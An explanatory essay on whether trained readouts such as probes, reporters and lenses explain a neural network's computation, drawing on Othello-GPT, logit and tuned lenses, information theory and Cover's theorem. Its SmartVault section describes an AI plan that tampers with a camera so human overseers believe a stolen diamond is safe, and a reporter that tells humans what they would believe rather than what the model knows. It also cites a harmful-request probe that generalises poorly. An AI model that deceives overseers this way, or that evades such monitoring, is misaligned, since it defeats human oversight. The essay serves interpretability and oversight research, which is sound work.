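# Does a trained reporter explain a neural network, or only replace its output layers?

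## Activations, output layers and the readouts trained on them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts up to billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading the finished weights. Researchers often study what a network has learned by training a second, much smaller model on the numbers that pass between the network's layers and seeing which questions the small model can answer. They disagree about whether those answers explain the large network or only show what can be built on top of it.

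### Cutting a network in two

A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a fairly small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. Each of its layers produces 512 activations for every move in the transcript.

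The last part of a network, its output layers, turns activations into the answer. In an ordinary image classifier, the last layer computes one weighted sum for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities.

Write $t$ for the early part of the network, which maps an input $x$ to the activations at some chosen layer, and $o$ for the output layers, meaning everything after that point. The whole network is then

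$$f(x) = o(t(x)).$$

The researcher chooses where to cut the network, and nothing in the network itself determines that choice. Cutting Othello-GPT after layer four gives a different $t$ and $o$ from cutting it after layer seven, although $f$ is the same.

A readout is any function from activations to an answer, so $o$ is already a readout. To train another, a researcher freezes $t$ (holds its weights fixed) and fits a new function $r$ to examples with known answers. For each example, the computer runs $x$ through $t$, passes the activations to $r$, compares $r$'s answer with the known one, and adjusts $r$'s weights. The combined network computes $r(t(x))$. The original network is the one that supplied $t$ and that the researcher wants to explain.

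Engineers also train new output layers on frozen networks, for reasons unrelated to explanation. In a tutorial for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, Chilamkurthy describes taking an image network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet (1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories), freezing all of it except the final layer, and replacing that layer with a new one that has random weights. Only the new layer learns the new task. The aim is to get a good classifier with little computation. Critics of trained readouts start from their resemblance to this method.

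The functions $o$ and $r$ do differ in how they were trained. Training on the original task shaped $t$ and $o$ together, whereas $r$ was trained afterwards and had no influence on $t$. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a disconnect, in which the original network is trained once and then only generates features for the new classifier. The two may also have different tasks. In one of Belinkov's examples, the original network classifies a text as favourable or unfavourable, while the new classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

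### Probes, held-out accuracy and interventions

A probe is a small trained readout for one property. The usual form is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined as

$$r(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and softmax is the function that converts scores into probabilities. Such a probe can weigh the activations and add them up, and nothing more. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine, which take readings without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, they fitted probes at increasing depths to predict the same labels as the network itself. The error rate was 99% at the raw image and 31% at the deepest point they measured, and it fell at nearly every step in between.

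A nonlinear probe has at least one intermediate layer of its own, so it can combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can. Li and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT, which had received only lists of moves, never a board. They trained the probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained a linear probe to tell whether a disc belonged to the current player or to the opponent, and it was correct more than 99% of the time.

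All these figures are accuracies or error rates on held-out examples, which the researchers kept out of the probe's training. Nanda and colleagues set aside 1,000 games for this. Testing on held-out examples can reveal that a probe has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not show how the probe will do on examples of another kind, where accuracy can be much lower. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe trained to recognise malicious requests from the activations of the language model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on prompts like those it had trained on and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful prompts.

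Probes only read activations, whereas an intervention changes them to see whether the network's behaviour changes too. Li and colleagues chose one disc to flip in an Othello position. Holding the probe fixed, they adjusted the activations little by little until the probe's output showed the disc flipped, then ran the rest of the network. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations that the edit had not touched. If the network then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, the edited activations contributed to its predictions.

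Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler edit worked about as well. They added a multiple of the probe's own direction to the activations at each layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction that the linear probe associates with, say, "belongs to the current player", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They tested this on 1,000 positions, counting as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed, judged by the altered board. Without the edit there were 2.72 errors per position on average, and with it 0.10. Any such experiment runs the original output layers $o$ on changed activations. A probe's accuracy, by contrast, depends on $r$ and $t$ only and would be the same if somebody had deleted $o$.

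### Readouts that take questions

A reporter is a trained readout that answers questions about the knowledge encoded in the original network. Unlike a probe, which is built to answer a single question, a reporter takes the question $q$ as a second input, so its answer is $r(q, t(x))$.

A verbalizer is a readout that is itself a language model and turns another model's activations into text. The term is used in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Some verbalizers need no training, because an unmodified copy of a language model can often take in activations from another copy. Others are trained on pairs of questions and answers, including the oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). In one of that paper's examples, the model under study reads a film review, and the researchers copy three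 lists of activations from its layer 18. They then give the oracle a prompt containing three placeholder symbols, followed by a question about whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add one copied list at each placeholder, rescaled to match the size of the activations already there. The oracle then runs as usual and writes its answer in words.

### The SmartVault

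The best-known argument for training a reporter comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. To predict well, the network may have to represent facts that never appear on camera. They ask how to train a model to report those facts.

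"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and too many actuators for the owner to operate by hand. An AI system operates them instead. Its core is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show afterwards. The system searches through many action sequences, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a human judge, and carries out the sequence that scores best.

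The scoring is weak because a plan that keeps the diamond safe can lead to the same video, and so the same score, as a plan that loses the diamond but makes the camera show it in place. But if the predictor predicts a picture of the diamond because the camera will have been tampered with, its computation must account for the tampering somewhere.

In the notation above, $x$ is the early video plus the actions, $t$ computes what will happen in the building, and $o$ renders the result as video. Christiano and colleagues add the reporter as a second "head", an extra output branch that shares all of $t$ with the predictor but answers questions instead of producing video. They admit that a real network need not divide so neatly. In an appendix, they describe a predictor that does. It compresses its representation of events into a list of numbers $z$, which one function turns into the later video.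 The reporter takes $z$ and a question as input.

Someone has to supply the training answers, but people cannot label the cases that matter most, because in those cases the video would fool them. The baseline proposal is therefore to train on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, human observers can follow everything it does, and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

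### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. One, the direct translator, maps the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think in coarser categories such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and report which category its location falls into.

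The human simulator takes from the activations only what a person could have observed, which is the early video, the actions and the predicted later video. It does its own reasoning from these observations, as a human would, and answers with the conclusion regardless of what else the predictor represents. This involves no intent to please or deceive.

Both answer the same question, whether the diamond is still in the vault. In the first two cases below, a human can tell what happened, so these cases could appear in the training data. In the third, the plan exploits a quirk of the camera's transistors that no human understands, and the video still shows a diamond after the robber has taken it.

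| Case | Diamond still there? | Human judgement | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor catches the robber in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber clumsily covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| The plan corrupts the camera's memory by an unfamiliar route and the robber takes the diamond | No | Yes | No | Yes |

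The two reporters give identical answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish them either if people can label the held-out cases. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it alone reproduces them. The report also examines penalties meant to tip training towards the direct translator. According to the report, there is no obvious reason to expect one reporter over the other without some such measure.

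The example of diamonds and robbers leaves a lot vague, so the report also works through a version in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead and a fixed rule determines the next state from the present one. The people of this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by positing objects that sit still, flicker or travel. The predictor has learned the real rule. Its internal state $t(x)$ is a probability distribution $p$ over complete histories $c$ of the grid, and its output layers sample a history from $p$ and output the counts.

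Now ask how probable it is that an object of type $k$ will be at a certain place at a certain time. Each such object is in fact some pattern of cells. The direct translator looks for the pattern:

$$r_{\text{direct}} = \sum_c p(c)\,\big[\,c \text{ has the cell pattern of } k \text{ there and then}\,\big]$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator first reduces each history to its counts and then applies $p_H$, the probabilities that a person would assign to different histories $g$ of objects after seeing those counts:

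$$r_{\text{human}} = \sum_c p(c) \sum_g p_H\big(g \mid \text{counts}(c)\big)\,\big[\,g \text{ has an object } k \text{ there and then}\,\big]$$

Both formulas take $t(x)$ as input, so both are legitimate choices of $r$. But the second discards everything the predictor represents about individual cells at the step $\text{counts}(c)$, and the counts are exactly what the original output layers print. Anyone with enough of the predictor's printed forecasts and a good model of human reasoning could therefore compute the human simulator's answers without looking at an activation.

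## The objection that a trained readout is only a new output layer

A human simulator could answer every question that people can check and still reveal nothing about the SmartVault's predictor beyond what its video shows. Critics suspect that trained readouts in general have this problem. A researcher who trains a probe follows the same steps as an engineer who adds a new classifier to a frozen image network, and nobody treats the engineer's classifier as an account of how the old network worked. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this doubt about grammar probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asking whether a probe's accuracy at labeling parts of speech means that the activations encode grammatical structure or just that the probe has learned the task.

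The full argument has four premises:

1. A reporter keeps the early part of the network, $t$, and swaps the output layers $o$ for a new function $r$.
2. Training fits $r$ only to labels that people supply.
3. So $r$ may be any function of the activations that matches those labels, whether or not the original network computes it.
4. An interpretation is a claim about the original network, and such a claim can be false even when every label is right.

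This objection might show that no trained readout interprets a network, in which case researchers who want to understand networks should give up on trained readouts. Or it might show only that a readout's accuracy is not enough to establish that it interprets the network. Researchers could then keep using trained readouts, but they would need other evidence as well.

### An XOR head on an AND network

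A very small network makes the argument concrete. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden layer of three units:

$$h = (x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1 x_2).$$

The output layer uses only the third unit and outputs 1 if that unit's value is above 0.5. The network therefore computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Now freeze the hidden layer and train a new linear head on labels for XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The weights $(1, 1, -2)$ fit perfectly:

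$$r(h) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Third unit | Network's answer (AND) | New head's answer (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The head is right on every possible input, so more accuracy tests would not reveal a mistake. But the original network does not compute whether exactly one input is on. Its output layer ignores the first two units, and only the head's weights combine all three units into XOR.

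In fact the head could not have failed. Give it a constant term as well, and write $y_{01}$ for the label wanted when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and so on. Then

$$r(h) = y_{00} + (y_{10} - y_{00})\,x_1 + (y_{01} - y_{00})\,x_2 + (y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00})\,x_1x_2$$

matches any labels whatever. There are 16 ways to label four inputs with zeros and ones, and a linear head on this hidden layer can produce all 16. Its success on XOR was guaranteed before training began, so it carries no news about what the network does with its hidden units.

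Two other facts about the example favour trained readouts. A linear head that receives only $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets at most three of the four XOR cases right. The product $x_1x_2$ is the hard part of the problem, and the original network computes it. The narrow claim that the hidden layer makes XOR available to a weighted sum is therefore true of the network.

If the labels had been for AND, the formula would give a constant of 0 and weights of $(0, 0, 1)$, so the new head would use the same single unit as the network's own output layer. Anyone who concluded from these weights that the network's answer depends on the product of the inputs would be right. The training method and the accuracy are the same in both cases.

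### How far each premise holds

Premise 1 correctly describes the wiring of a probe, and of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues draw as a second head. The word "swaps" is slightly inaccurate because the original output layers stay in place, but that doesn't help a defender much, since $r$ does not depend on them. How much of the computation $r$ takes over from $t$ matters more. The linear probes on ResNet-50 improved greatly with depth, and the network's layers account for that improvement. So a new output layer can be very shallow and still succeed mostly because of the old network.

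Premise 2 is true of ordinary probes and of the baseline proposal for the SmartVault. It is also true in spirit of the Othello probes, whose labels came from the rules of the game rather than from the network. But it is false of trained readouts that learn to match the network's own output, because they use no outside labels. The premise also leaves out a limit that $t$ imposes. If two inputs produce identical activations, no $r$ can tell them apart, whatever labels it was trained on.

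"Any function" in premise 3 is too strong. Training searches a set of functions that the researcher chose in advance, and the set may not contain one that fits. For example, Li and colleagues' linear probes fitted the labels "black", "white" and "empty" poorly at every layer. A linear probe on Othello-GPT has 512 weights and a constant for each label it can assign to a square, while Nanda and colleagues' held-out games contain tens of thousands of positions. A probe of that size cannot match arbitrary labels on so many unseen positions the way the XOR head matches labels on its four inputs.

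A more careful version of premise 3 would be that labels cannot be used to distinguish between functions that agree on all the labelled cases. This is hard to dispute, and the direct translator and the human simulator are two such functions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two ways an accurate probe can mislead. The activations may encode the property even though the network's behaviour does not depend on it, or they may not encode it, and the probe has instead memorised its examples or picked up surface patterns. Some critics go further and argue that training uses the network as raw material for whatever function fits the labels.

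Christiano himself raised a version of this worry in an online discussion of the report on eliciting latent knowledge. He thought the main question was how complex an interpretation has to be to extract what a network knows. If it has to be quite complex, it is hard to judge whether it reveals structure inside the network or is "simply making up the structure and relationships that the researchers were looking for". If a simple interpretation is enough, he hoped that penalties like those in the report would easily pick out the direct translator.

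The XOR head is a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, because it has only three weights and still computes something that the network does not. A readout has to be simple relative to the number and variety of cases it fits, and four cases are too few for even the simplest linear head.

Premise 4 is the most secure of the four, and experiments support it. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% before these random layers to 2% after them. It would have been wrong to infer from the 98% accuracy that the network had learned to recognise digits.

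*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a more controlled case. The researchers trained text classifiers whose activations did not contain a certain concept, then trained probes to detect it. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's own task, the probes scored about 50%, no better than guessing, as they should have. The probes' accuracy rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation in the data, even though the concept was still absent, because the probes could predict it from the features the classifier used for its own task.

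The opposite error is to assume that a network needs a property because it is present in the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks came to encode properties their task did not require. Smaller networks did the task about as well, but probes on them scored lower, so spare room in the activations probably contributes to this encoding. Networks that encode unneeded properties are closer to the AND network, which carries everything needed to compute XOR but never computes it.

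All this applies only if the readout is meant as an interpretation. Someone who only wants correct answers makes no claim about the original network and can ignore premise 4.

### What the strong conclusion would need

The premises establish that an accurate readout may not correspond to anything the network does. The conclusion that no trained readout interprets a network needs a further premise, such as that a function fitted to outside labels never corresponds to what the network computes. The head trained on AND labels is a counterexample to that premise, because training gave it exactly the weights that describe the original output layer.

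The objection is also false in the more cautious form that such a function might correspond to the network's computation, but nobody could ever have evidence of it. Researchers can test a readout in ways that do not involve its labels. Nanda and colleagues did this by pushing Othello-GPT's activations along their probe's direction, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The original output layers produced those moves and had no part in the probe's training.

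The comparison with an engineer's new classifier doesn't supply the missing step either. It concerns where $r$ came from, which doesn't settle whether $r$ matches something in the network. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that their "measuring instruments" have trainable parameters of their own. Ordinary instruments also need adjusting. Someone has to mark a thermometer's scale using outside standards, such as melting ice, but the thermometer still measures the temperature of the water it is placed in. The critic can fairly answer that a thermometer has one or two adjustable numbers while a probe may have thousands, but this difference of degree doesn't justify rejecting every trained readout.

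The weak conclusion needs no extra premise. It is sometimes taken to mean that accuracy is worthless as evidence, which doesn't follow. Let $C$ be the claim that the network computes a property and $A$ the observation that a probe for it is accurate. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

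The last factor measures how much the accuracy should change anyone's mind. For the XOR head it is exactly 1, because the head would have been accurate whatever the network was doing. It is larger than 1 when a probe would probably have failed if the network had not computed the property. So to judge how much a given accuracy counts as evidence, we also need to know how well the same probe would have done without that computation.

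*Representation in large language models* (2025) defends probes on similar grounds. If every probe for a property fails, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the activations carry no information about it. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry at least correlational information about the property, perhaps because they track another property correlated with it. This answers the claim that probes teach us nothing, but it does not refute the weak conclusion, because the AND network also has correlational information about XOR.

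### Readouts that borrow the network's output layer

If the trouble comes from training a new output layer, one remedy is to use the old one. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running list of activations:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the list and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Everything that happens after layer $\ell$ therefore amounts to

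$$o(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\big)\Big).$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$r_{\text{logit}}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing. Because there are no labels and no training, premises 2 and 3 do not apply.

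In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The intermediate predictions were often sensible. After the text "GPT-3, an", the lens gave "enormous" and "massive" before the final layers predicted the beginning of "autoregressive". Nostalgebraist also explained why the lens might not work on other networks. A network could carry out the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its activations into new coordinates at every layer. It would contain the same information, but the lens would return nonsense.

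An untrained readout can evidently mislead too, because the borrowed output layer receives activations in a form it was never trained to handle. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the untrained lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had been given. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and the gap between its average predictions and the model's own was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the gap between Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

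Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a translation into the format of the last layer and then applies the original output layer:

$$r_{\text{tuned}}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and list of constants $b_\ell$. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ leaving the activations unchanged, and adjusts both until the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training does not use the actual next token in the text, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model has missed.

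The table compares the readouts for the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 activations per token and a vocabulary of 50,257.

| Readout | Trained part | Trained numbers per layer | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | 0 | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | Translation into the last layer's format | About 2.6 million | The model's own output |
| Linear probe for a yes-or-no property | The whole readout | 1,601 | Labels from outside |

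The probe has far fewer weights than the tuned lens, but the more important difference is what each is trained to predict. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models read sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-symbol probabilities were known. The researchers trained one set of lenses on these probabilities and another on the models' own outputs. In the middle layers, the lenses trained on outputs came closer to the true probabilities than the models' final predictions did. A lens trained on the true probabilities could have learned the process from its labels. The lenses trained on outputs never received the true probabilities, so the researchers conclude that the models form a better prediction in the middle layers and then depart from it in later layers. However, a simple map fitted to erratic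 outputs could average away some of the errors by itself.

### Tests of the tuned lens

Besides measuring the lens's accuracy, Belrose and colleagues tested whether it relies on the same features of the activations as the model. They searched for the direction in the activations whose removal changed the lens's output most. To remove a direction, they replaced the activations' value along it with its average over the data. They then looked for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they removed each of these directions from the model's activations, let the remaining layers run, and measured the change in the model's output.

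At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. To check whether the lens's output and the model's output moved the same way, the researchers replaced the contents of the ten most important directions in Pythia 160M with values from a different text and compared the resulting shifts. The shifts agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

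These tests make it very unlikely that the lens relies on features irrelevant to the model's output. They do not establish that the lens shows the model's intermediate steps, and newer work suggests that it often doesn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out that a planet was Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", though only in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower at best. The researchers attribute this to the lens predicting the kind of answer from early cues and then giving the most likely answer of that kind. If so, the tuned lens does some of the later layers' computation itself, and the original objection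 applies to it even though it is trained to match the model's output rather than human labels.

They found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's trained matrix did almost nothing. Its whole advantage over the logit lens there came from the constants $b_\ell$, which are the same for every input. The tuned lens matched the model's predictions better because it had learned which tokens the model tends to predict in general, regardless of the text being processed.

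Gurnee and colleagues prefer what they call the Jacobian lens, which has a matrix of the same size as the tuned lens's but does not fit it to any target. The matrix comes from measuring how small changes to the activations at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad r_{\text{Jac}}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

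Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text, with $t'$ no earlier than $t$. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, this lens recovered the steps more often than either of the others. On the multi-step questions, removing its directions from the model changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Yet through most of the network it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is the usual measure of a lens's accuracy. The tuned lens, which was the best by that measure, was the least useful for finding out what the model was doing on the way to its answer.

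The Jacobian lens may not suit every model. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, with its best settings, the lens was roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens at ranking the right token highly.

Borrowing the output layer also limits these lenses to returning tokens, and some of the information in a model may have no matching token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which are lists of numbers that make a model perform a certain task when added to its activations. Neither the logit lens nor a tuned lens could recover the answers from them. Even in the model where tuning helped most, more than 94% of the tokens the tuned lens returned were unrelated to the correct output. This tuned lens could only rescale each activation separately, so one that used a full matrix might have done better.

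The restriction is clearer in Othello-GPT, whose output layer has an entry for every move but none for "this square belongs to the opponent". Similarly, the SmartVault's predictor outputs only video, so its output layers can't be used to determine whether the diamond is there when the camera footage is false. To read out a property that the network never outputs, someone has to connect the activations to a human concept. Probes and reporters do this with labels.

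## Why finding information in activations proves little

If a probe is accurate on new examples, the network's activations carry information about the property the probe was trained to detect. This is little evidence that the network has learned anything about that property, because the information was already in the input and even an untrained network can pass it on to its activations.

### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

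The entropy of a property $Y$, written $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between $Y$ and some data $Z$ is the average reduction in this uncertainty when someone learns $Z$:

$$I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

The definition assumes that this person draws every conclusion that $Z$ permits, however long the calculation takes.

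If the four input pairs to the small AND network are equally likely, XOR is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two inputs determine XOR, so they carry 1 bit about it, and so do the three hidden units. The network's answer carries less. If the answer is 1, both inputs are on and XOR must be 0. If the answer is 0, which happens three times in four, XOR is 1 with probability 2/3, and 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits, so the answer carries 0.31 bits about XOR.

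The information fell on its way through the network, and it could not have risen. According to the data processing inequality, for any function $t$,

$$I(Y; t(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

Anyone who has $X$ can compute $t(X)$, so $t(X)$ cannot support a conclusion about $Y$ that $X$ does not. The two sides of the inequality are equal if different inputs always give different activations. A second function can then recover $X$ from $t(X)$, and applying the inequality to that function gives the reverse inequality.

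Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model from Google that many researchers had probed for grammar. They assumed that no two sentences give the same activations, which is plausible because there are far more possible lists of real numbers than sentences. BERT's activations then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for any other function $g$ of the input, because the readout

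$$r(h) = g(t^{-1}(h))$$

first recovers the input from the activations and then computes $g$. A strong enough probe can therefore extract anything that is computable from the input, including whether the sentence has a prime number of letters. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about BERT.

They also reject the common preference for simple probes. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than $H(Y \mid Z)$, so subtracting it from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task, but they consider this a false choice because the two are the same. This follows if probing aims to measure mutual information. But if the answer is known before anyone trains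 a probe, there is good reason to choose a different aim.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that when a mathematical problem has one correct answer, the question $X$ determines the answer $Y$, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$. If a model's activations preserve the question, they therefore carry full information about the answer, even when the model cannot solve the problem.

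### Language models preserve their input

Pimentel and colleagues argued for their assumption without proving it, and there was some reason to doubt it because several operations in a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, turns many different lists of activations into the same list. Still, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that ordinary language models, which process text from left to right, give different activations for different texts.

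Their proof takes two different texts and treats the distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability 0 of falling in. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different activations. Because there are finitely many texts up to a given length, random initial weights give all of them different activations with probability 1. The researchers also show that training by gradient descent preserves this property.

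They also looked for exceptions among the last-token activations for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer they tested. The smallest distance between two activations in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a match. Their algorithm recovers a text from its activations one token at a time, starting with the first and trying candidates until the activations match. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without a mistake, taking an average of 28 seconds each. It needs the activations at every token, though in principle those at the last token determine the whole text.

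The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no cases of different inputs producing the same activations in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but it found a small number at 4 bits. The proof also does not cover some common training methods, such as clipping large gradients. It applies only to language models, so it does not settle how much information about its input an image classifier preserves.

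The moves in an Othello transcript determine the board. Othello-GPT's activations therefore determined the full board with probability 1 even before training, when all its weights were random. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found that fairly simple probes could extract this information from the trained network, but they cannot have found that training put it there.

Injectivity also limits what a failed probe can show, because the activations carry information about any property that the input text determines. If every probe for such a property fails, this shows only that none of those probes could extract the information, although *Representation in large language models* counts such failure as good evidence that the information is absent.

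### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Few researchers use probes powerful enough to reconstruct a text. But even a linear probe that takes thousands of activations as input can match labels that have nothing to do with the network. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated how often this happens.

Treat $m$ examples as points in $n$ dimensions and label each of them yes or no, which is possible in $2^m$ ways. The points are in general position if no more of them than necessary lie on a common flat surface. In a plane, for instance, no three may lie on one line. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1. A linear classifier with a constant term can then fit

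$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

of the labellings, by the version of the formula in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013).

The four inputs of the AND network are points in a plane, so $n = 2$ and the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite. The hidden layer has three dimensions, which adds one more term to the sum and brings the total to 16.

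*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines how Cover derived the count by adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if the boundary between yes and no can pass through the new point without changing any of the old labels, because a slight turn then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. The number of labellings therefore satisfies

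$$C(m+1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n-1).$$

Dividing the formula by $2^m$ gives the share of labellings that the classifier can fit, which equals the probability of getting at most $n$ heads in $m - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. The shares below are for $n = 4{,}096$, the number of activations per token at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Labelled examples | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
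| 4,097 | All |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | Exactly half |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | About 1 in $10^{17}$ |

The first row follows because 4,096 tosses cannot give more than 4,096 heads. With 8,194 examples there are 8,193 tosses, and "at most 4,096 heads" is exactly as likely as "at most 4,096 tails".

If a network's activations have enough dimensions, a linear probe trained on 4,000 sentences can fit the labels perfectly even if a coin toss decided each one. A perfect fit to the real labels is then no evidence about the network. Once the number of sentences exceeds twice the number of dimensions, the share of possible labelings that a probe can fit perfectly falls so steeply that a perfect fit is very unlikely to be chance.

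A linear probe may be able to fit fewer labellings of real activations than this. If the activations lie in a smaller subspace, Cover's theorem applies with the dimension of that subspace, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains. More generally, points that are not in general position allow fewer labellings. But nonlinear probes are more flexible and can fit more.

### What held-out examples leave open

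Testing on held-out examples solves the problem of accidental fit. If coin tosses decided the labels, training would not help the probe label new examples, and it would get about half of them right. On 1,000 held-out examples, its accuracy would rarely be more than 3 percentage points from 50%.

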